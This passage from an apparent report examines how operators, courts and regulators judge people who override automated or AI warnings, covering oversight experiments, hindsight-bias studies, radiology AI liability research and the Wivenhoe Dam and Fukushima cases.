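The group with one option also made the best decisions in the first nine situations, because the AI always left the correct action available. Groups with two or four options did no better than the group with all six, so in this experiment blocking bad options improved safety only when it left the person no real decision to make. This approach would be much less attractive in a real system that sometimes blocked the correct action.

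Participants could still refuse the one action, but they did so only about 3% of the time. Faas and colleagues regard refusal as a pseudo-choice because it couldn't save the drone. They measured feelings in people with little experience of drones and nothing at stake, so the results can't show whether a professional who feels less responsible also checks less. It is also unclear whether participants assigned the missing responsibility to the AI, because the paper's summary reports no difference between groups in how responsible they held the AI, while its results include a significant difference.

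*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues that a decision-support screen can act as a "moral buffer" between a person and the consequences of a decision. An operator whose screen shows a single button marked "accept" might not feel that the decision was hers, even though her name would be on the record. Gaube and colleagues consider it an especially serious failure when a company gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. If an operator needs a manager's permission to stop the line, the record should name the manager too.

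### Defensive decisions and defensive records

A defensive decision is one that someone makes because it will be easier to justify, even though another option looks better. Operators can be defensive when they follow a warning or when they override it. One might stop a grid connection on a weak warning because nobody gets fired for following the system. Another might keep a pipeline running despite a warning because the control room has always accepted a pump start as a good enough explanation.

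The audience also affects what people write. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which professionals from advertising agencies discussed an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, but it could also make them favour information that was acceptable to the people they answered to. In a control room, an operator might record an acceptable reason for an override, such as "pump start, as on the 3rd and the 11th", when the true reason was "The refinery complained last time and I didn't want another argument". The true reason would be more useful to an owner who wanted to prevent the next accident.

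Fear of a lawsuit can distort the record further. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked people eligible for jury service to judge hypothetical companies that had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to punish a company more if it had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save. A company that had put a higher value on each life could face a larger award, even though a higher value makes safety improvements easier to justify. Participants may have used the figure as a starting point for the award. They might also have thought it callous for a company to put a price on deaths it expected.

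These results come from hypothetical cases, which are a poor substitute for a trial, but they give lawyers who know of them a reason to discourage written risk analysis. Calculations like this report's stopping thresholds could look bad in court. An operator who wrote "0.3% chance of a leak, below our threshold" would have given a sound reason for not stopping, but after a rupture a lawyer could present the note as proof that she knew the danger and put a village at risk anyway.

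Operators who must answer for a decision on record may write for a future court, making every entry read "all procedures followed, no concerns", or they may write nothing and settle the matter by phone. Either way, the owner can't find out which explanations are usually wrong, and the operator loses evidence that might have defended a reasonable decision. Records made at the time also help others check later accounts, as in the inquiry into how engineers operated Wivenhoe Dam during the 2011 Brisbane floods.

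An owner can reduce the pressure on operators by setting the stopping thresholds in advance. The operator then records what she saw and which rule she applied, and doesn't have to put a value on lives on the spot. A court may still see the calculation behind the thresholds, but the people who chose the figures answer for it.

### What the rules require

US pipeline rules require only part of this record. Under the control-room rule, a company must record shift changes and other handovers between controllers. It must also keep documents showing that any departure from the procedures required by that rule was necessary for safe operation. This doesn't clearly cover every leak alarm that a controller overrides, because instructions for responding to a leak may come under a different rule. A company could therefore comply without keeping a list of its overrides.

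Engineers have a separate duty when someone overrules them. If this endangers life or property, the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires them to notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The American Society of Civil Engineers' code requires members to explain the consequences of overruling them clearly and promptly to their clients and employers if public safety may be at risk.

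These codes cover a manager who overrules an engineer's warning about a tunnel, and apparently also one who prefers an AI model's reassurance to the engineer's judgement. They don't require an engineer to report that she has overruled a machine. Many control-room operators aren't members of an engineering society, so the codes may not bind them.

The European Union's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Crude oil pipelines aren't on that list, and a tool that only suggests efficient switching plans may not count as a safety component.

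- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to have automatic event logging throughout its lifetime.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

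None of these articles expressly requires an operator to record why she overrode a warning. A log might show that the system recommended a shutdown at 02:40 and that the pumps kept running, but contain no record of the pump start. Six months is also a very short time to keep logs when failures develop slowly. At North Hyde, more than six years passed between the oil sample and the fire.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed infrastructure uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

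A company can comply on paper by including a person in the process who has too little influence to act as a safeguard. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns of this "procedural theater". Faas and colleagues argue that oversight with only pseudo-choices shouldn't satisfy the AI Act. To detect it, an inspector could check whether operators ever reject a recommendation and what happens to them when they do.

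### A useful override record

A useful record captures what the operator knew before anyone knew the outcome. Software should fill in as much as possible, so that she has only a few short entries to write. Her reason should lead to a testable prediction, with a time limit after which she will stop the line. The record should also include the best evidence against her decision, because an entry that lists only supporting evidence doesn't show whether she considered the alternative.

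Suppose the operator in the 02:40 case had kept the line running but lowered the pressure and sent a crew to look. Her record might read as follows.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 02:40. Possible leak, km 0 to 40. Nine barrels missing over five minutes. | Software, saved before she can reply |
| **Readings** | Inlet 41 bar, outlet 28 bar. Both flow meters working. | Software |
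| **What the system didn't know** | Upstream pump started at 02:30. The leak software doesn't receive pump signals. | Operator |
| **Reason for the override** | Pump starts set off the same warning on the 3rd and the 11th. Crews found no leak. | Operator |
| **Evidence against** | Outlet pressure is 1 bar lower than after those two starts. | Operator |
| **Decision** | 02:43. Keep running at reduced pressure. Crew sent to the village. | Operator |
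| **Option rejected** | Stop at once. Refinery would run short by morning. | Operator |
| **Test and time limit** | Flows should match by 02:55. If they don't, stop the line. | Operator |
| **Who decided** | Operator on duty, who can stop the line without permission. | Software, from her login |
| **Second person** | Shift lead saw the readings at 02:46, before hearing the explanation. Agreed, but asked for the crew to check the valve at km 31 as well. | Shift lead |
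| **Later changes to the advice** | None. | Software |
| **Outcome** | Flows matched at 02:52 with the pump still running. Crew found no oil at 03:50. | Software and crew, added later |

The operator can write the reason, the evidence against it and the test in a minute or two, and add the rest once the time limit has passed. Corrections should be added as new, dated entries, and nobody should be able to edit an earlier entry. The outcome belongs in a separate part of the file, so that a reviewer can assess the decision before learning whether there was a leak.

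## How do people judge an override once they know the outcome?

People judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended in an accident, even when they are told to consider only what was known beforehand. In medicine, they also tend to blame an expert more for a mistake if an AI system had given the right answer.

Psychologists distinguish two biases in these judgments. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even if everyone agrees on how likely that was. If an operator overrides an alarm and a leak follows, someone with hindsight bias thinks she should have known the alarm was real. Someone with outcome bias may accept that the alarm was probably false, given what she knew, and still think she decided badly.

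### A flood and a railway accident

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played each of 76 Stanford students one of three recordings about a new drawbridge. The city had to decide whether to pay an attendant to raise the bridge in winter if the river threatened to flood. In one version, a planning committee was still discussing whether to do so. In the other two, the city had decided against it, a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge in its first winter, and a flooded bakery was suing. The witnesses gave almost the same evidence in every version.

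An attendant would cost the city $100,000 a year whether or not there was a flood, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Hiring the attendant was therefore worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%, and the students had to apply this threshold.

Before the flood, 24% of students (6 of 25) wanted the city to pay for an attendant. After it, 57.7% (15 of 26) held the city liable for not having paid for one. In the third version of the experiment, the judge warned students about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but 56.0% (14 of 25) still held the city liable. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warning. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that more successful studies had made people give reasons why something else might have happened, rather than only imagine it.

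The evidence in the recordings supported the majority who had judged in advance. The river had reached dangerous levels in only 5 of the previous 60 years, or 8%, and even then something would have had to jam under the bridge. Still, Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people may underestimate a danger that hasn't happened yet, which could explain part of the difference between judgments made before and after the outcome was known.

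A flood in the first winter is also evidence about the risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the yearly risk is 5% and a 40% chance that it is 15%, so the overall risk is 9%. After one flood, the estimate should rise to almost 12%, above the limit. But the city didn't have this evidence when it decided, and in a negligence case the court considers what the city should have known then.

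The railway experiment is closer to an override, although the warning came from a regulator and a company, not an operator, went against it. In *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999) showed people eligible for jury service a video about a railway that a regulator had ordered to stop running trains on a hazardous stretch of track. Some had to decide whether the railway should comply. Others learned that it had kept running trains and had an accident, and had to decide whether it should pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

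*What Juries Can't Do Well* (Hastie and Viscusi, 1998) reports that 33% of those judging in advance decided against the railway, compared with 67% of those judging afterwards. The two groups answered different questions, but this doesn't easily explain the difference. Punitive damages required proof that the company had knowingly disregarded a grave danger, which should be harder to establish than a reason to keep a safety order in force.

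Whether an accident had happened affected people's judgments, but its size made little difference. The share against the railway was 66% when the accident caused $240,000 of damage and 68% when it caused $24 million. Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million, nearly ten times the smaller loss. Hastie and Viscusi take this as a sign that jurors don't weigh costs against benefits. But jurors had some reason to ignore the amount of damage, because it was partly luck too, and the same track could have caused a much worse accident.

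Hastie and Viscusi also gave the case to 95 US state judges. In advance, 15% decided against the railway, and afterwards 25% did, a difference that could be due to chance. But the judges' estimates of how likely an accident was almost doubled in hindsight, as the jurors' did. The judges apparently demanded more evidence of recklessness before punishing anyone. They had also enrolled in a course on law and economics, so they may have been more comfortable with cost-benefit reasoning than other judges. The oil company Exxon, which had an interest in how juries award punitive damages, paid for part of the research.

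The law professor Richard Lempert objected that nobody in the study had discussed the case as a jury would. Hastie and Viscusi replied in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards* (2002) that, judging by earlier research, group discussion is unlikely to remove a strong individual bias.

### When everyone knows the odds

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked students to rate other people's decisions about medical treatment and gambling. The students knew the outcome and everything the decision makers had known. In one case, a doctor chose an operation that kills 8% of patients. Students showed outcome bias, rating decisions as better when they turned out well, although those who were asked about it said the outcome shouldn't count.

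Outcome bias may also have affected the flood experiment. Students who held the city liable put the yearly chance of a flood at 17.8% on average, close to the 15.9% given by those who had wanted an attendant beforehand. Some may therefore have decided to blame the city first and then chosen a probability above 10% to justify it, a possibility Kamin and Rachlinski could not rule out.

An override record protects better against hindsight bias than against outcome bias. If the operator wrote at 02:43 that the chance of a leak was 0.3%, and gave her reasons, it is harder to claim later that the leak was obvious. But people can still judge the override a bad decision just because a leak followed.

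Without a record of the readings and reasons behind an override, however, it can be reasonable to treat the outcome as evidence of how careful the operator was. Suppose a careful operator overrides warnings only when the chance of a leak is 0.1%, and a careless one overrides them when the chance is 2%. If each overrides 30 warnings a year, the careful operator has a 3% chance of at least one leak and the careless one has a 45% chance. An investigator who knows only that one of them had a leak that year, and had no reason to suspect either beforehand, should be about 94% sure that it was the careless one. If the investigator can see the record, the leak is much weaker evidence.

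### When the AI was right and the person was wrong

The best evidence on how people judge someone who disagreed with AI comes from radiology. Bernstein and colleagues (2025, *NEJM AI*) gave 1,334 US adults a short account of a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share of participants who sided with the patient or the patient's family.

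| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| **AI missed it too** | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| **AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong** | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| **AI found it** | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| **AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false** | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, a correct AI warning raised the share of people who sided against the radiologist by 17 percentage points, and learning that half the AI's alarms were false more than removed the increase. The same information had a smaller effect in the cancer case, where the share fell from 78.7% to 73.1%. With roughly 136 people in each group, that fall could easily be chance. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people assume AI gets everything right until they learn otherwise.

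An error rate can make a bad override look reasonable. In the invented leak detector example, the operator should have stopped, but her lawyer could tell a jury that more than nine in ten alarms were false, and the jury might well sympathise. The other side could say that the detector catches 95% of leaks, which would make overriding it sound reckless even when it wasn't. To judge the decision, jurors would need to know the chance that this particular alarm was true and how high that chance had to be to justify stopping.

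### Looking before the machine does

In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues returned to the brain-bleed case, this time with an AI that always found the bleed and a radiologist who always missed it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants each read one of two versions. The radiologist looked at the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result.

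AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 74.7% (106 of 142) of those who read about the single look sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) for the double look. The lower figure is close to the 56.3% who did so in the earlier study when there was no AI.

The second look didn't help the patient, because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Participants may have taken the second look as a sign of care, or given the radiologist credit for forming an opinion without the AI's influence. The study can't separate these explanations, because looking twice provided both a sign of care and an independent opinion. It also doesn't show that looking twice makes diagnoses more accurate.

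An operator usually can't study the readings before an alarm sounds, but if an AI model recommends how to respond, she could record her own assessment before opening the recommendation. That might protect her from blame and would also show whether the AI had changed her mind.

### Ordinary and unusual advice

How people judge an override also depends on whether the AI recommended ordinary practice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, described a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. US adults rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

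When the AI recommended the standard dose, accepting its advice scored 5.77 and rejecting it scored 3.87. The gap was much smaller when it recommended the unusual dose, with accepting at 5.09 and rejecting at 4.55. A doctor who rejected the standard dose was departing from both the AI's advice and normal practice, so the low score doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting the AI's advice.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and added German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the independent experts on whom German courts rely heavily. They were more lenient than the lay groups, but still rated rejecting standard advice 0.72 points lower than accepting it. The gap among US adults was 0.71, down from 1.90 in the original study. The drop could mean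 that people now expect less of AI, or only that the samples differed.

An operator who keeps pumping after a leak alarm is usually like the doctor with the lowest score, because she is going against company procedure as well as the alarm. An operator who rejects an AI's unusual plan for rerouting power and uses the normal one would probably face less criticism.

### From the hospital to the control room

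The effect found in radiology would probably run in the same direction for infrastructure but differ in size. Participants read a short account and answered alone. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) notes that participants had fewer details than real jurors would. In a trial, experts for both sides would explain what the radiologist could have seen, and the AI's warning would be one piece of evidence among many.

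In both settings, the evidence survives and looks clearer afterwards. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse a specialist who didn't. A graph of the pressure at Marshall would have a similar effect, because it would show one line falling to zero and staying there, without the other screens, calls and alarms that competed for the crew's attention.

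A history of false alarms is harder to convey in a short account. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports that only 12 of the 65 radiologists surveyed thought their brain-bleed software's false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and only two trusted the software when it contradicted their first impression. A juror who reads about one correct warning sees disagreement with the AI as an exception, although it is routine for radiologists like these. In a control room with thousands of alarms a week, the history of false alarms could matter even more to the defence.

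Infrastructure decisions also involve more people. The radiologist decided alone, but the second restart at Marshall involved an operator, an analyst, a shift lead and a supervisor. Jurors might excuse an operator whose colleagues agreed with her, or they might blame the owner for the whole group's mistake. The radiology studies tested neither possibility. The flood and railway experiments show that people also judge a city or a company more harshly in hindsight, but no machine had warned either of them.

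Jurors might be even harsher when many people are harmed. The railway experiment found no effect of the amount of damage, but it varied the damage in dollars rather than the number of deaths, so it is weak evidence about how a jury would treat a tunnel collapse that killed a whole crew.

### The decisions that nobody judges

Courts and inquiries mostly see overrides that ended in an accident, which is only one of the four possible outcomes of a warning. Hastie and Viscusi similarly point out that the jury in an accident trial sees a single case in which someone took too few precautions and harm followed. It doesn't see the cases in which the same precautions were enough, or in which someone paid for precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

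In the earlier example of 200 leak warnings, an inquiry would examine the one override that led to a leak, but probably not the 47 needless stops. A $50 million spill deserves more scrutiny than any single $200,000 stop, but the stops cost $9.4 million in total, which also matters in judging whether the operators' policy was a good one.

A needless stop can lead to a lawsuit if it hurts someone, as in the US case *Carroll v. Otis Elevator*. Somebody, probably a child, pressed an escalator's emergency button, and the sudden stop injured a shop worker. The jury had to consider whether the bright red button was too tempting. Judge Frank Easterbrook pointed out that designers make such buttons easy to find because the buttons prevent rarer and much worse injuries. The jurors could see the injured worker but not the people who would be hurt if the button were harder to find. In a pipeline case,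 the jury instead sees the harm from not stopping, such as oil in a village's fields, but not the customers who kept their supply each time an operator correctly overrode a false alarm.

This one-sided selection also makes hindsight bias harder to remove. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors assess the defendant's conduct before hearing the outcome, but jurors would probably guess that there had been an accident, because otherwise there would be no trial. A company's reviewer would also guess the outcome if managers sent only the overrides that ended badly.

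The owner can keep the outcome from influencing the reviewer by mixing the override that led to a leak with, say, 15 randomly chosen ones that didn't, and removing the outcomes from all 16 records. If the reviewer criticises only the override that led to the leak, the operator probably made an unusual mistake. If the reviewer criticises ten of the 16, most of the bad decisions did no visible harm, and the owner needs to change how the whole control room responds to warnings.

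## What have courts and inquiries asked of those who set warnings aside?

Courts ask whether a person who set a warning aside acted as a reasonable person in the same post would have, given what people knew at the time. They compare a dam engineer with a competent dam engineer, not with the best in the country or with someone who knows how the flood turned out. Judges can still disagree about the same facts. In the disputes over Wivenhoe Dam in Australia and the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, a lower court found negligence and a higher court reversed the finding in each case. The warnings came from rainfall forecasts at Wivenhoe and from a computer model of a possible tsunami at Fukushima, not from live alarms.

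### Civil, criminal and safety questions

In a civil negligence case, someone who has suffered a loss tries to make the person or company they blame pay for it. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the loss. In English-speaking countries, they normally have to show that each of these is more likely than not.

A criminal conviction can lead to punishment, so the prosecution has to prove negligence beyond reasonable doubt. A judge who is 70% sure that a manager should have foreseen an accident could find against him in a civil case but would have to acquit him in a criminal one.

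Safety investigators want to prevent future accidents, and they can identify a cause without finding that anyone acted unreasonably. After the Washington Metro collision, the NTSB concluded that constant alarms had desensitised the controllers, but it didn't think the controllers could have foreseen the crash.

The U.S. Code bars lawyers from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages over that accident, partly because courts and investigators ask different questions, though no reason is stated in the law itself. The agency's rules on staff testimony, which appear alongside *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2014) in the Code of Federal Regulations, are meant to preserve its impartiality and avoid spending public money on purposes other than its own. If a finding could be used to decide who pays for a spill, companies would have more reason to fight over its wording, and witnesses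 might tell investigators less.

The bar covers the agency's conclusions, including the probable cause. It doesn't cover a "factual accident report", which the Code of Federal Regulations defines separately and which contains the results of the investigator's work. Lawyers also can't avoid the bar by having an expert repeat the conclusions. In a helicopter case described in Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, the judge struck both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

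In a damages trial over the Marshall spill, jurors could therefore see the pressure readings and Enbridge's ten-minute rule, but not the NTSB's conclusion that staff had given too much weight to the analyst's interpretation. An expert would have to reach that conclusion independently, using the evidence.

### Wivenhoe Dam, 2011

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, stores drinking water and holds back floods. When heavy rain was forecast in early January 2011, engineers could release water early to make room for it. But that would submerge rural bridges and, if the rain fell elsewhere, waste part of the city's water supply. By 11 January the dam was so full that the engineers had to release large volumes to keep it from failing, while tributaries downstream were also in flood. Homes and businesses flooded in Brisbane and nearby Ipswich. Water from the dam made up 39% to 51% of the peak flow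 measured just above the city.

A sports shop that had flooded led a lawsuit on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. It sued the employers of the four flood engineers who had run the dam during the storm. Two worked for the dam's owner, Seqwater, one for a contractor, SunWater, and one for the state of Queensland.

The engineers had drafted their own manual, which put the safety of the dam first, then the city, then the bridges. In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court of New South Wales found that the manual also required them to use rainfall forecasts when choosing a strategy and deciding on releases, and that they had not followed these requirements. The judge called these "systemic failures" rather than reasonable mistakes made in the heat of the moment, and held all three defendants liable. The shop's expert had simulated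 other ways of running the dam, and the judge accepted that the shop would have stayed dry under the one that started releasing water earliest.

Two years later, in *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), three judges of the New South Wales Court of Appeal reversed the decision against Seqwater. SunWater and the state had already settled. Seqwater won because the judges read the manual differently and applied a lower standard of care, not because they found forecasts too unreliable to use. They agreed that the engineers had to take forecast rain into account.

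The judges disagreed about how the manual required engineers to predict the water level. The trial judge thought the engineers had to assume that they would release no water, and the appeal judges did not. Suppose the water in a dam is at 67.5 metres, and forecast rain would raise it to 69 metres with the gates shut but only to 68.2 metres with the releases already planned. If the manual calls for larger releases once the predicted level exceeds 68.5 metres, the engineers must make them under the trial judge's reading but not under the appeal judges' reading. The trial judge's findings of negligence for 6 to 9 January depended on the assumption that no water would be released.

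The appeal judges also gave the engineers more room for professional judgement. Since the manual did not create legally enforceable standards, they asked whether the engineers had followed a reasonable interpretation of it. On 2 January, for example, an engineer had declared an earlier flood over when the water was 10 centimetres above its normal full level. The judges did not consider this negligent, because water level measurements were uncertain and no significant rain was forecast.

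Queensland law gives public authorities extra protection from liability. Where it applies, an authority is liable only if no authority with the same functions could properly have considered its conduct reasonable. If seven in ten competent dam authorities would have released water early and three would not, a court might find the three negligent under the ordinary standard but probably not under this one. The trial judge had held that the protection did not apply to Seqwater, but the appeal judges decided that it did. Seqwater's engineers had followed a strategy set by the senior flood engineer, who worked for SunWater, and their failure to depart from it did not meet the test for liability.

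Seqwater won partly because of the lower standard. But also, without the assumption that no water would be released, the evidence did not show that a flood engineer had to choose the strategies the trial judge considered reasonable. That weakens the original findings under the ordinary standard too.

The engineers also wrote a report after the flood, and the Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry examined whether it described strategies they had chosen during the flood or ones they had reconstructed later. This would have been much easier to settle if the engineers had recorded their strategy and the predicted water level on each shift.

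### Fukushima, 2008 to 2011

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where a tsunami disabled the cooling systems on 11 March 2011. In 2002, a government earthquake research body had estimated a 20% chance that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 would cause a tsunami off north-eastern Japan within 30 years. It thought such an earthquake could happen anywhere along an ocean trench that passes Fukushima, including stretches with no record of one. In 2003, it rated its confidence in the location and the probability as C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D.

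In 2008, TEPCO's engineers had a contractor model the tsunami that would follow an earthquake off Fukushima like one that struck further north in 1896. The model gave a height of up to 15.7 metres. The ground around four of the reactors was 10 metres above the reference sea level, so the water there could be 5.7 metres deep.

The engineers presented this result to the deputy head of the nuclear division on 10 June 2008, according to the judgment published by Courts of Japan. They told him that keeping the water out would take a wall about 10 metres high, or a lower one with a breakwater offshore. When he asked about the 2002 assessment, one engineer replied that it gave no clear grounds for its conclusion, but that it couldn't be ruled out scientifically and the regulator's reviewers would expect TEPCO to use it. The deputy head asked for more work on the probabilities, the permits for a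 breakwater and ways to protect equipment. The plant kept running, and by early August the plan was to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment and to build defences based on the result.

Public prosecutors decided not to charge anyone, so court-appointed lawyers prosecuted three former TEPCO executives, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. The lawyers argued that TEPCO should have shut the plant down until the defences were ready, not that it could have finished a sea wall in time.

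This made their case harder. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, a commentary on the case, law professor Maeda (2025) explains that courts judge how foreseeable an accident was in relation to a particular precaution. The appeal court considered a shutdown a drastic step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity, so it required stronger evidence of danger than it would have for a milder precaution. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals on 5 March 2025, accepting that the 2002 assessment did not show a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami above 10 metres. The acquittals became final six days later, and the trial ended with nobody held criminally responsible (The Japan Times, 2025). One of the three defendants had died before the ruling.

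This reasoning resembles the reasoning behind the stopping threshold, but that threshold also depends on the possible loss, which is enormous in a nuclear accident. The prosecution argued that the public expects absolute safety from a nuclear plant. According to Maeda, the courts instead weighed the seriousness and foreseeability of the harm against the value of the electricity.

Justice Kusano of the Supreme Court agreed with the acquittals but suggested that there might have been a criminal case over a different failure, that of not promptly reporting the 2008 calculation to the government. Reporting a calculation costs almost nothing compared with closing a power station, so it should require much less certainty.

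TEPCO's shareholders brought a civil case on the company's behalf. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court found that the assessment was "scientifically credible", according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion. It found that a fifth had also failed in his duty, but only from about July 2010, and it was not convinced that defences ordered that late would have prevented the accident.

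The Tokyo High Court reversed the award on 6 June 2025 because the executives could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. The judges said the directors' duty depended on weighing the severity of an accident against the importance of the electricity supply, given what was known at the time. They also said that the Cabinet Office's disaster-prevention staff had worried, before the assessment's publication, that it would be a poor basis for large investments in safety. The published version warned users about its limited data.

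Relying on the wrong estimate could have been expensive, whether it was too high or too low. A study that TEPCO received in 2004 put the chance of a tsunami reaching 10 metres at one reactor at slightly below 1 in 100,000 a year, using a method that was still under development. With a loss of ¥13.3 trillion, the average loss would be about ¥130 million a year. The government's estimate of a 20% chance of an earthquake over 30 years is about 0.7% a year, but it covers the whole trench. If one in ten of those earthquakes would have flooded the plant, the average loss would be nearly ¥10 billion a year. If defences had cost ¥2 billion a year, a figure invented for illustration, they would have been far too expensive on the first estimate and well worth building on the second.

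The people who had to leave their homes brought separate cases, in which they could succeed against TEPCO without proving negligence.

| Who was judged | What the case turned on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Executives, criminal trial** | Whether they could foresee the danger clearly enough to require a shutdown | Acquitted, final in March 2025 |
| **Executives, shareholders' suit** | Whether they failed in their duty to the company | Liable in 2022, reversed in June 2025 |
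| **The state** | Whether using its powers over TEPCO would have prevented the accident | Not liable |
| **TEPCO, evacuees' suits** | What damage the accident caused | Liable without proof of fault |

In June 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled for the state, by three votes to one according to JAIF, a nuclear industry association. In January 2024, the Tokyo High Court also rejected a claim against the state. Its judges were not satisfied that an order to TEPCO would have prevented the accident, whether or not officials could have foreseen the tsunami, according to the Ministry of Justice's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*.

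On 22 January 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more group lawsuits, leaving TEPCO liable but not the state. TEPCO lost another case at the Sendai High Court on 16 October 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

### What decided the cases

The reliability of the forecast mattered most at Fukushima. The 2022 finding that the assessment was credible didn't settle how much TEPCO had to do about it, because a forecast can be scientifically credible and still too weak to justify closing a power station. An owner who receives an AI model's warning would face a similar question. The model's test results from before the accident would be better evidence of what the owner should have believed than the fact that the warning proved correct.

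The Wivenhoe dispute was mainly about the written procedure. The manual helped the shop at trial because the judge could measure the engineers' conduct against it, but it left enough room for interpretation to help Seqwater on appeal. Beta Offshore's instruction to shut down the San Pedro Bay line if the software indicated a leak was much less open to interpretation. An operator who broke that rule would probably find it harder to argue that she had followed a reasonable reading of it.

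Common practice in an industry can help a defendant, because it is evidence of what competent people considered necessary. Japan's Supreme Court relied on such evidence in a 2017 decision about a train that derailed on a curve in 2005, killing 106 people. The prosecution argued that the railway's leadership should have had an automatic stopping device installed there. But the law did not require one, most other railways had not installed them on curves, and the company did not consider this curve unusually dangerous.

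TEPCO's peers disagreed. According to the slides from June 2008, two other nuclear operators were basing their plans on the 2002 assessment, while Tohoku Electric intended to ask experts about not using it. The slides also included a 2004 survey of seismologists, who on average gave a weight of 60% to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench and 40% to the view that it wouldn't happen off Fukushima. The criminal courts put more emphasis on the fact that regulators and local authorities hadn't fully adopted the assessment. A court that treated seismologists as the relevant peers might have been less sympathetic to TEPCO.

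The cost of precaution depends on which precaution the other side proposes. In February 2008, TEPCO's engineers had already prepared slides about spare pump motors and waterproofing buildings to protect against a tsunami of about 7.7 metres. These measures might not have been enough against the much larger tsunami in 2011, but they were an option between carrying on and shutting down completely.

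Asking experts for advice can also count in a defendant's favour. In another shareholders' case, a Japanese judge refused to block the restart of two reactors at the Shika plant, saying that directors would not normally breach their duty by restarting reactors after experts had examined their safety (Japan Today, *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*). But those reactors stayed shut down during the review, while Fukushima ran throughout TEPCO's study. A study is a much better reason for delay if it has a deadline and the owner reduces the danger in the meantime.

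Poor records made it harder to establish what TEPCO's leaders had known. The slides on waterproofing were for a meeting with top executives on 16 February 2008. A manager later told prosecutors that those present had approved the tsunami plan, but the executives denied that he had explained it. The minutes recorded no instructions and no discussion of tsunamis. The High Court concluded that the manager had explained the slides, because he had handed them out, but that nobody had approved a plan. It gave less weight to his claim that the plan was approved partly because prosecutors had questioned him as a suspect, so he might have wanted to reduce his own responsibility.

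## Who pays when the override, or the warning, was wrong?

When an override leads to an oil spill, the pipeline's owner usually pays first and then tries to recover money from insurers and anyone else who contributed to the damage. The cost of a needless shutdown mostly stays with the owner and its customers, because nothing has broken and there is usually nobody to sue. Nobody can sue an AI system, so when its advice contributes to a loss, courts have to divide that loss among the people and companies involved.

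### Following the money at San Pedro Bay

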